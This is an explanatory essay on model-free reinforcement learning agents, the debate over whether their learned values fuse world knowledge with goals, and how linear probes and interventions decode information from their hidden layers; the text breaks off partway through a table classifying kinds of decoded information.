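# Decoding World States and Future Events from the Hidden Layers of Model-Free Agents

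## Model-free agents, action values and hidden layers

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many of its well-known game-playing programs are *model-free*, meaning that they learn from experience and reward without a separate component that predicts what the environment will do next. Most are also neural networks, and an experimenter can record everything a neural network computes between its input and its output. In these intermediate computations, researchers have found game variables, information about later events and, in one family of agents, whole plans. These findings fit poorly with a common description of model-free agents, which says that the values they learn fuse facts about the world with the agent's goal.

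### States, rewards and values

A small maze from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), the field's standard textbook, illustrates the basic terms. The maze has 47 open squares, and the *state* is the square the agent stands on. In every state, the agent can take four *actions*: up, down, left and right. Each action moves the agent one square, or leaves it in place if a wall or the edge of the maze is in the way. After each action, the environment returns a single number, the *reward*. The reward is 0 for every move except the one that enters the goal, which earns +1 and ends the episode.

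A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For the maze, it could be a table of 47 arrows. More generally, it gives a probability to each action in each state.

The *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In the maze, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, but transitions can also be random. In another of Sutton and Barto's grids, a crosswind of varying strength pushes the agent upward. An agent that steps left from the square beside the goal has a one-third chance each of reaching the goal, landing one square above it, or landing two squares above it. P does not depend on reward, so moving the +1 to a different square would not change P if the walls and wind stayed the same.

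The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by γ once for every step of delay. With the maze's γ of 0.95, a reward two steps further off counts for about 90% as much. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours policies that reach the goal sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward would count.

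Most of the later argument is about the *state value* V(s), the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows a given policy. Under the best policy, a square next to the goal has value 1 and a square one step further back has value 0.95. The start square, 14 moves from the goal by the shortest route, has value 0.95 to the 13th power, or about 0.51. Value is different from reward, as Haas illustrates with coffee in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*. Grinding the beans is not rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee, which is rewarding.

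The *action value*, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose a square has the goal directly above it, walls to its left and right, and open floor below. Moving up earns the reward at once, so its value is 1. Moving left or right hits a wall and wastes a turn, so its value is 0.95. Moving down wastes two turns, one to leave and one to come back, so its value is about 0.90. An agent needs only these four values to act well, because it can pick the action with the largest one, even though the values don't specify which square each action leads to.

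### The Q-learning update

If the agent had the transition function, it could calculate the best action values directly, because they satisfy an equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over every possible next state. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states according to their probabilities. This is one form of the Bellman equation, and solving it in this form requires knowing P.

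Q-learning, which dates from 1989, reaches the same values without P. The agent starts with a table of guesses, say all zeros. It takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′, and changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the new estimate of the action's value minus the old value in the table. The step size α, 0.1 in the maze, sets the fraction of that error corrected in each update.

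Value spreads backward from the goal at about one square per episode. In Sutton and Barto's runs, the first episode took about 1,700 steps, but only the final move into the goal earned a reward, raising its entry from 0 to 0.1. The earlier moves changed nothing because their rewards and value estimates were all zero. If the agent takes the same route to the goal in the second episode, the second-to-last move now leads to a square whose best entry is 0.1, so its own entry rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. The final move's entry then rises to 0.19.

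In the Bellman equation, the transition function P weights a sum over next states. The update instead uses the single s′ that the environment produced, and the agent then discards it. Over many visits, a next state with probability one third turns up in about a third of the updates, so the average comes out as if the agent had used P. According to Sutton and Barto, this works in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks in a suitable way. P therefore affects every entry of the finished table, but the table does not contain it. For the maze, the table holds 188 action values (47 states times 4 actions), whereas a full table of transition probabilities would have 8,836 entries.

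Some model-free agents do keep their transitions for a while. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, and trained it on random draws from a replay memory of the last million frames. They still class the method as model-free because it never constructs an estimate of the game emulator. The distinction between model-free and model-based agents is not sharp, however. Sutton and Barto describe a model-based agent called Dyna-Q, which is Q-learning plus a table of what followed each action the last time the agent tried it. Between real moves, Dyna-Q makes extra updates on entries from that table. With 50 extra updates per move, it learned the maze in about three episodes, against about 25 for plain Q-learning. In a world without randomness, its table is not so different from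 a replay memory. DQN uses its replay memory only in training, so experiments on the trained agent examine a network that picks its moves without it.

### An agent with an explicit model

*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes a model-free method as one that aims to "learn a controller without learning a model", and a model-based method as one that learns a model first and derives the controller from it. Textbooks still begin with this distinction, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as the first fundamental division among the algorithms. Here, an *explicit model* means a component that its designers built or trained to predict what the environment does next, given a state and an action.

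*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, a model-based agent with three learned parts. The first turns recent observations into an internal state. The second, the dynamics function, takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third turns any internal state into move probabilities and a value. Before each move, MuZero uses these parts in a tree search over sequences of hypothetical actions, with 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games. Q-learning has no counterpart to the dynamics function. A Q-network also estimates the value of actions the agent does not take, but it does not predict a next state from which to continue the search.

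Schrittwieser and colleagues also removed the model to see what it contributed. They kept the network design, replaced the training objective with a Q-learning objective, gave the network a single output for action values, and dropped the search. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, this version learned more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a much lower score.

MuZero is trained only to predict policy, value and reward accurately along the imagined sequence. Its internal state need not match the true state of the game or hold enough information to reconstruct the screen. "Model-based" therefore describes an agent's parts and how it uses them, but leaves much open about what its activations contain. The same is true of "model-free", which is why researchers examine the activations of model-free agents.

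### Agents that act without action values

Q-learning agents choose actions by comparing action values. Many other model-free agents learn the policy directly. Their network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out well. Two of these methods recur in the work on decoding, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and IMPALA. PPO (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) limits the benefit of changing the policy a lot in a single update. IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) collects experience on many machines at once.

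Both are *actor-critic* methods in their usual form. The actor is the policy and the critic is a learned state value V, which serves as the yardstick for "turned out well". In the simplest version the agent computes

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

after each move. If δ is positive, the move went better than the critic expected, and training makes that move more likely in that state. The next state s′ is again a sample from the environment, and again there is no P.

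Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that policy-gradient methods can act without stored values but still need a value estimate to learn, because something has to measure how successful an action was. They discuss models of animal behaviour, but the point applies generally. For an agent trained with PPO or IMPALA, "the value" usually means one number per state, and a separate output gives the preferences among actions.

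### Trunk, heads and hidden state

The input to Mnih and colleagues' DQN is the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The first layer slides 16 small filters across the frames, and the second slides 32 filters across the first layer's output. A third layer of 256 units combines all of the second layer's outputs. The output layer has one unit per legal action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and each unit gives its action's Q-value.

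A unit's *activation* is the number it produces for a particular input. The DQN's three hidden layers produce 6,400, 2,592 and 256 activations per input. These layers form the *trunk*, and a *head* is the small final part that turns the trunk's activations into a value or a choice of action. In the DQN's head, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's 256 activations, plus a constant. The head outputs at most 18 Q-values, so the trunk can hold much more information than the outputs reveal.

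Actor-critic networks typically have two heads, one for the policy and one for the value. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shared trunk as the usual practice when the input is an image, though Schulman and colleagues used separate policy and value networks in their simulated robot tasks. In a shared trunk, training for the policy and training for the value both shape the same activations, so information decoded from them could come from either.

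A single frame often leaves out things the agent needs, such as which way a ball is moving or what lies behind the last door. The DQN uses a stack of four frames to address this. A *recurrent* network has a longer memory. At each time step it combines the new input with a list of activations from the previous step, producing a new list, its *hidden state*, that it passes to the next step. IMPALA's networks apply filters first, then a recurrent layer of a common type called an LSTM, then the two heads. Murphy describes the hidden state as an implicit summary of past observations. It is implicit in that no one assigns a meaning to any particular number in it.

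An experimenter with a copy of the trained network can read all of this by letting the agent play and recording the activations of a chosen layer and the state of the game at every step. For a recurrent agent, the hidden state is the natural place to start, because anything the agent remembers from earlier steps has to pass through it.

Researchers usually interpret the recorded activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier or regression, usually linear, to predict one chosen variable from them while the agent's weights stay fixed. A linear probe for a ball's height, for example, is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, with the weights chosen to match the true height as closely as possible. Its score on new recordings measures how well the height can be read from that layer, but a good score alone does not show that the agent uses the information.

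Most of the evidence comes from four sorts of agent:

- Atari networks, which learn to play 1970s and 1980s video games from the screen image, either by Q-learning or with an actor and a critic.
- AlphaZero's network, which takes a board position and outputs move probabilities and a predicted result, in chess and, in agents of the same design, the connection game Hex.
- OpenAI Five, a recurrent agent that learned the five-against-five video game Dota 2 with PPO.
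- The Sokoban agents, recurrent networks that learned by a model-free method to solve a box-pushing puzzle in which a bad push can be impossible to undo.

Unlike the other agents here, the full AlphaZero program is not model-free, because it uses the rules of the game to search. Its network does no search, and researchers can study it separately, but it learned its move probabilities by imitating the results of searches that used the true rules. A finding in this network is therefore weaker evidence of what trial and error alone can produce than the same finding in a DQN would be.

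## The claim that a model-free value fuses facts with goals

The idea that model-free values mix facts about the world with the agent's goal comes largely from research on animals. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain has two systems for choosing actions, and describes both in terms of reinforcement learning. One system, which the paper identifies with the prefrontal cortex, searches a tree of possible consequences, as a model-based agent does. The other, which it places in a deeper region called the dorsolateral striatum, works like Q-learning. It stores, or *caches*, a single number for each action in each situation, summarising the long-run reward the animal can expect.

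A cached value takes little computation to use, because the animal only has to look it up. But cached values are, as Daw and colleagues put it, "divorced from the outcomes themselves". They contain no information about whether the reward was food or water, or how the action led to it.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent can press lever A or lever B, and each press ends the episode. Lever A gives juice, worth 10 to the agent, on half of all presses and nothing on the other half. Lever B gives a food pellet, worth 5, every time. The value of A is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the value of B is 1 × 5 = 5.

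Suppose a Q-learning agent has trained until its table entries for A and B are both 5. An agent with an explicit model instead stores the probability that A gives juice (0.5), the probability that B gives a pellet (1), and how much juice and pellets are worth. When it has to choose, it multiplies each probability by the worth of the outcome.

Suppose the juice becomes worthless, say because the agent has just drunk its fill. The agent with the model replaces the 10 with 0, recomputes A as 0.5 × 0 = 0, and chooses B, all without pressing either lever again. The Q-learning agent's entry for A stays at 5 until the agent next presses A, because the update changes only the entry for the action just taken. With a step size of 0.1, the first press lowers the entry to 4.5 and the second to 4.05, and it would take 16 presses to bring it below 1. An agent that always picks the larger value would stop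 pressing A after one press, so it would choose correctly while its value for A was still 4.5 instead of 0.

Tasting the worthless juice somewhere else would not help the Q-learning agent. In simulations by Daw and colleagues, both the model-free system and the tree-search system could learn from contact with a devalued food that it was now worth less, but only the tree-search system used that knowledge when choosing an earlier action, such as the lever press that led to the food.

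The value 5 for lever A is the product of two unknowns, the probability of juice and the worth of juice. It could come from a probability of 0.5 and a worth of 10, but also from 1 and 5, or 0.25 and 20. The *narrow fusion claim* is that the value output by itself does not separate facts about the world from reward, which is plainly true of a single number. But someone who already knows that juice is worth 10 can divide to recover the probability, and values learned for many different rewards in the same environment can reveal much more about its dynamics.

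### The outcome devaluation test

Making the juice worthless is a simplified version of a standard experiment in animal psychology, *outcome devaluation*. As Drummond and Niv (2020) explain, the experiment distinguishes between two old theories of what an animal learns when it is trained to press a lever for food. On Edward Tolman's theory, the animal learns that the action leads to the outcome, so it should press less if it no longer wants the food or if pressing no longer produces it. On Edward Thorndike's theory, reward strengthens a link between the situation and the response, and the outcome is not part of what the animal learns.

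In a typical version, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then go to a food tray, called the magazine, to collect a pellet. With the lever removed, the experimenters reduce the pellets' value, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. Finally, the rats get the lever back, but no pellets arrive during this test. If pellets did arrive, a rat could learn from new experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a purely cached value would fall.

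Daw and colleagues describe results that fit one theory or the other, depending on the training. Rats with moderate training press less after devaluation. Rats with extensive training on one lever and one food keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit. But rats with two actions that earn two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

To explain this, Daw and colleagues suggest that each system tracks how uncertain its own values are, and that the more certain system controls the action. Early on, tree search is more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. Later, cached values become reliable, while tree search still makes small errors at every step. With a second action and a second food, the same amount of experience gives the animal less practice with each, so tree search keeps its advantage. Their simulations reproduced the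 pattern seen in the rats.

Shea (2008) treats immediate sensitivity to devaluation as the signature of a system that encodes what an action leads to. Insensitivity is harder to interpret. In one experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, inactivating a small area of the prefrontal cortex made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. The rats must still have had information about the outcome, even though it had stopped controlling the lever press. Daw and colleagues would place that information in the model-based system, so the experiment doesn't show that a cached value contains it. But it does show that failing a devaluation test is much better evidence about which information controls an action than about which information an animal has.

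Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent has an explicit model either. Suppose the two-lever agent can see a gauge of the juice's current worth, and the reading varied during training. The reading is then part of the state, and Q-learning will learn a separate value for A at each reading, 5 when the gauge shows 10 and 0 when it shows 0. This agent would abandon lever A as soon as the juice became worthless. The test separates the two kinds of agent only when the learned values don't already cover the change in worth.

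### Representations that describe and direct at once

Philosophers have a more general version of the same idea. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. Used as an inventory, the list is *descriptive*, and if it doesn't match what is in the bag, the list is wrong. Used as a shopping list, it is *directive*, and a mismatch is the shopper's mistake. Millikan argues that some representations are descriptive and directive at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

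The simplest example is a hen's food call. The call brings the chicks to the food, so it is directive. It works only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it is also descriptive. The call leads directly to action, so a chick doesn't need to form a belief that food is there, combine it with a desire to eat, and conclude that it should go. Millikan therefore considers such representations more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useful only to an animal that can combine them.

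Millikan's examples are animal signals, perception, intentions and social norms. The paper does not discuss reinforcement learning, but its idea extends naturally to cached values. The 5 for lever A is accurate only if pressing A brings 5 on average, and its function is to make the agent press A whenever no other action has a larger number. The Q-learning agent has no separate belief about juice and no separate desire for it.

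The fit isn't perfect. The hen's call depends on a definite fact, that there is food here now, whereas the 5 is accurate in any world where the average comes to 5. The directive half is also questionable. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner qualifies, because it could lead someone to a shop, a neighbour or the garden. A state that always prompts the same behaviour is a trigger. The table entry for pressing A can only contribute to pressing A, so by Ward's standard it looks more like a trigger.

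Other writers draw the line between describing and directing in different places. Haas defends a theory on which an organism desires something when it attributes reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. On that theory the 5 is a desire to press lever A, with no record of what the pressing is for. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) places the mixing earlier than the value. It notes that reinforcement learning normally assumes two separate components, a descriptive representation of states and a prescriptive reward function, and proposes that both could instead emerge together from the agent's goal. The two-lever example assumes the states are already given, so it can't show this kind of fusion.

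Millikan's account sets a demanding standard for calling a representation fused. A pushmi-pullyu representation combines a description and an instruction that the animal cannot separate to use the description for another purpose. If it could, it would have two representations joined together. Information that a researcher decodes from an agent could still be fused by this standard, since a decoded plan, for example, might be useful only for the goal the agent learned it for.

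### Acting without values

Some researchers doubt that animals or agents need values to choose actions at all. If they don't, a claim about values might seem to miss what actually drives behaviour. Fox and Loewenstein describe critics who want to replace value-based models of behaviour with policy-gradient models, which learn the policy directly. Their reply, that such models still need values for learning, rests on the learning rule:

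∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

J is the expected total discounted reward under the policy π, and ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. The rule makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to its value. The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, replaces Q with the discounted rewards that followed the action. Fox and Loewenstein call such a value "volatile", because the agent uses it for an update and doesn't keep it.

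Their argument is about learning, but the two-lever example shows that the finished policy also fuses facts with goals. Suppose a policy-gradient agent has learned a numerical preference for each lever. If the juice becomes worthless, the preferences change only through the rewards of later presses, so at first the agent is as likely to press A as before. The preferences also hold less information than the Q-values. In the usual formula for turning preferences into probabilities, adding the same amount to both leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the preferences needn't record whether the levers give rewards of 5 or 500.

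Some psychologists go further and model habits without any values, in learning or in action. On this view, an action becomes habitual because the animal has repeated it in the same situation, and only the goal-directed system uses values. Such a habit would also survive devaluation without containing a fused value, so insensitivity to devaluation is weak evidence for cached values in particular. Artificial agents are an easier case, because their designers chose the learning rule and know whether it uses a value.

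### From one number to the whole agent

The *broad fusion claim* is that a model-free agent as a whole holds no information about the world separate from its values. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post on AI safety, comes close to this claim when it explains that a model-free agent usually has only its value function or its policy available. The post compares such an agent to a noughts-and-crosses player with a giant table that lists a move for every position. A commenter objects that AlphaZero without its search and OpenAI Five, both deep networks, are model-free and still seem fairly goal-directed.

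The step from the narrow claim to the broad one needs the following premises:

1. Each value the agent learns is a single number that does not separate facts about the world from reward.
2. Training asks the agent for nothing except values.
3. The agent has learned nothing except its values.

The broad claim follows from the first and third premises. The first premise is the narrow claim. The second is true of plain Q-learning, but the third follows from it only if a learner contains nothing beyond what it is trained to output.

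For a lookup table, the third premise is true by construction. The table for the maze has 188 numbers, all of them action values, and nothing else in the agent changes during learning. The agent does receive its current square, but the designer supplies that as an address in the table. Together, the 188 values also reflect the layout of the maze, because they shrink with distance from the goal, but this information is not separate from the values. The step to the broad claim is therefore valid for a table.

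There are far too many possible screen images for a deep network to store a value for each one, so it has to compute the value from the image. The DQN produces 9,248 activations as it does this. The third premise is therefore a claim about those activations, and we can't tell from the design of the training whether it is true.

Imagine two networks that each receive a picture of a lever and output its value. The first recognises lever A and maps it directly to 5. The second has one unit whose activation is the probability of juice, 0.5, and another whose activation is the worth of juice, 10, and later layers multiply them. Their outputs are identical, so their Q-learning errors are too, and the error doesn't favour either design. Both would also fail a devaluation test, since neither receives any signal that the juice has changed. But if an experimenter set the unit for juice's worth to 0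 in the second network, the value of A would immediately drop to 0. The first network has no such unit to edit.

Only the product affects the error, so if the worth of juice never changes in training, the network gains nothing by keeping the two factors apart. This supports the broad claim, but many values depend on facts visible in the scene. In a game with a ball and a paddle, the value depends on where the ball is, so some layer has to respond to the ball's position before the network can output a good value.

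The reply is a good reason to expect present-state variables, meaning facts about the environment now. A ball position that can be read separately from the value would be enough to refute the broad claim as worded. The reply is a much weaker reason to expect *transition knowledge*, meaning knowledge of what each action would lead to, including actions the agent won't take. The agent with a model used this knowledge when the juice lost its worth. Without it, a network could hold an accurate record of everything on the screen and still keep pressing lever A.

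## What a successful probe shows

Probes can test the broad fusion claim, but a good score is hard to interpret because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the agent has learned.

### Training and scoring a probe

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical procedure to train probes on a Sokoban agent. The board has 8 × 8 squares with walls, four boxes and four targets, and the agent pushes a box by walking into it. The agent's network arranges its activations in a grid that matches the board, with 32 activations per square in each of its three recurrent layers.

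The researchers first chose a variable and its labels. One variable was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, labelled "up", "down", "left", "right", or "never" if no box would leave that square again before the episode ended. They recorded the agent's activations over 3,000 episodes and labelled each square at each step according to what the agent did later.

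The probe takes the list g of 32 activations for one square. For each label k it has a list of 32 weights, wₖ, and it computes a score:

lₖ = wₖ · g

The probe computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the activations and predicts the label with the highest score. Fitting the probe means converting the scores to probabilities and adjusting the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With five labels and 32 activations, there are 5 × 32 = 160 weights. The researchers tested the probe on 1,000 new episodes from a separate set of levels. Successive steps of one episode look much alike, so a probe could do well on familiar levels by memorising them.

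Accuracy, the share of labels the probe gets right, is a poor score here because most squares have no further pushes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 squares are labeled "never" and 25 are labeled with each of the four directions. A probe that always outputs "never" would be 90% accurate without decoding anything from the hidden layers.

The F1 score corrects for this. For each label, *precision* is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right, and *recall* is the share of the squares with that label that the probe finds. F1 combines them:

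F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The lazy probe has precision 0.9 and recall 1 for the label "never", so its F1 for that label is about 0.95. Its F1 is 0 for each of the four directions. *Macro F1* is the plain average over the five labels, here 0.95 / 5 = 0.19.

Another probe might find 20 of the 25 squares for each direction, label the other 5 "never", and wrongly assign each direction to 20 of the "never" squares. It also gets 900 squares right, for an accuracy of 90%, but its macro F1 is about 0.68. Bush and colleagues therefore report macro F1.

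### What a network can and cannot add

A fixed network computes its activations from its *input history*, meaning everything it has received so far. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what those activations can contain. If T is the variable of interest, X the input history and f the network, then

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about T but can't create any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this to the language model BERT and showed that, if no two sentences produce identical activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

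When a probe reads a ball's position from an Atari agent, that position was already on the screen, but the network can change how easy it is to read. Suppose a game shows two lamps, x and y, each 1 when lit and 0 when dark, and a door opens when the lamps match. No threshold on a weighted sum of x and y separates matching lamps from non-matching ones. But if a hidden unit computes the product xy, then x + y − 2xy is 0 when the lamps match and 1 when they don't. The hidden layer adds no information, but it lets a linear probe read whether the door is open.

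The same reasoning makes very large probes hard to interpret. A big enough probe on the raw Sokoban board could learn to solve the puzzle, or to imitate the agent, and so predict the pushes without the agent's activations. Pimentel and colleagues still argue that researchers estimating how much information is present should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because every probe gives only a lower bound on that information. But they also conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the network, and instead recommend studying how easily the information can be extracted.

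Researchers still disagree about probe size, according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Some favor small probes because their success is easier to credit to the activations, while others favor large ones because a weak probe misses information stored in a complicated form. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for reporting accuracy and complexity together, since either one alone is easy to game. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can read it and from how complex a decoder must be to extract it.

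Small linear probes seem the better choice for the fusion claims. Information about anything visible on the screen is almost always present in the activations, so detecting it shows little. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, which is also the first step of each unit in the network's next layer, so information that the probe can read is in a form that the agent's later layers could use directly.

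### Comparisons that make a score informative

Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation as a baseline, and the probes on the agent's activations did far better. A baseline probe that sees only one square is easy to beat, because it can't tell where the walls and targets are. When the researchers gave both kinds of probe a 3 × 3 patch of squares, the baseline improved a lot and the activation probes hardly at all. This suggests that the network had already gathered what it needed from elsewhere on the board into each square's 32 activations.

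An untrained network is often a hard baseline to beat. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's two trained layers, and 96.3% on an untrained layer that received the same word representations. Random weights mix their inputs but preserve much of the information in them, so untrained networks are also an important comparison in Atari.

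Hewitt and Liang's own contribution was the *control task*, which scrambles the labels. They gave each English word a part of speech at random, out of 45, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
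|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have fit almost any labels. Selectivity was lower on the untrained layer (20.6) than on the trained layers (26.0 and 31.4), apparently because probes on the untrained layer relied more on the identity of each word.

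In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues adapted the idea to Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They scrambled the boards instead of the labels, moving the contents of each cell to another cell by a fixed rule. The scrambled boards hold the same information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because the ideal solver is a pure memoriser, and they see no reason to penalise memorising, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes moved from a trained network to a random one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the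 labels can be encoded using the activations, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes a property, which is reasonable as long as selectivity is one comparison among several.

### Information that a network does not use

A probe can pass all these tests on information that plays no part in the network's behaviour. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came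 from the pretrained word representations that the networks started with. With random starting representations, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense was useful.

In a second experiment, networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe still detected it well above chance, with lower accuracy in smaller networks. A game-playing agent's layers might likewise encode a decoration on the screen that doesn't affect play.

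A probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the chosen variable. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on the word's identity instead. Similarly, a Sokoban probe for "left" might detect a target to the left.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines use by what happens when a variable is set to different values, and proves that a probe can decode a variable even if setting it never affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the image patches showing the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for those patches, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

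### Interventions and their side effects

To show that an agent uses the information a probe decodes, an experimenter has to edit the activations so that the probe's output changes, then check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's own weights to the agent's activations, to make it take a longer route than it normally would. They compared the result with edits of similar size in random directions. Lovering and colleagues tested behaviour without intervening on the activations, using Hex positions in which the agent had to use a pattern correctly or lose. Passing this test shows that the agent can act on the pattern, but not that the activations the probe reads are responsible.

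A successful edit can still mislead if it produces activations that never occur in normal play. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. An experimenter takes the first value from the point (r, 0) and the second from the point (0, r). Both points are natural, but the combination (r, r) lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* to explain why the problem is so common. They also found that three popular kinds of intervention produce such activations in real networks.

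In their worked example, a small network classifies an input as A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and otherwise as B. Two of the units respond to natural A inputs, and the third is inactive on every natural input. The experimenter computes the average difference between A and B activations and adds it to each of the two B inputs. The network now outputs A for both, as intended, but for one of them the output changes only because the normally inactive unit has switched on. The edit therefore works through a route that the network never uses for natural A inputs, and an experimenter looking only at the output would mistake this for confirmation.

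Grant and colleagues consider an unnatural activation harmless for many claims if the later layers ignore how it differs from natural ones. They also reduced the problem by training their interventions to stay close to the average of natural activations with the same variable values, though they warn that a hidden route may remain. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) simply flags edited activations that lie too far from the normal range, by default more than two standard deviations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence is strongest when restoring an internal state brings the behaviour back, removing it destroys the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples. In a game, it also helps if the predicted change is specific, because an edit that simply broke a Sokoban agent would be unlikely to make it solve the level by the longer route the experimenter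 had chosen.

### The dispute over decoding and representation

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains. They train classifiers on brain activity, often from fMRI scans, and many treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what the activity represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this view the *decoder's dictum* and argue that it is false.

There is a serious argument for the dictum. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, some later part of the brain must be able to read it. A neuron can plausibly compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear classifier is a rough stand-in for that later part. So the brain could probably use whatever information the classifier can extract. The review *Canonical template tracking* follows this reasoning when it says that above-chance decoding informs us of the content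 of brain representations.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" because they exploit any difference between conditions, including ones that the brain ignores. In one study they cite, classifiers decoded visual information with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from an area called V5/MT+. fMRI decoding of motion is also better in the primary visual cortex, even though V5/MT+ specialises in motion. Poor decoding can mislead too, since fMRI classifiers failed to find face identity in parts of the monkey brain where recordings from single neurons show it clearly. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* adds a simulation in which decimal features of numbers were enough to decode a binary representation, so successful decoding doesn't establish which scheme a system uses.

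Some of these problems disappear for artificial agents, because an experimenter can record every unit of a network exactly, whereas an fMRI measurement averages over a great many neurons. A linear probe can still be greedy, finding differences in exact recordings that the network doesn't use. Ritchie and colleagues use a modest notion of representation, on which an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system because of that information. A probe gives evidence about the first condition, and an intervention gives evidence about the second. Instead of interventions, they suggest linking the structure of the activity to a model of behaviour, such as one in which patterns further from the classifier's boundary go with faster responses.

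### Four kinds of decoded information

Even information that an agent uses may say little about its knowledge of the environment. That depends on what the probe's labels describe:

| Kind of information | What it describes | Example | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-state variable | A fact about the environment now | In Sokoban, this box is next to a wall | The current board |
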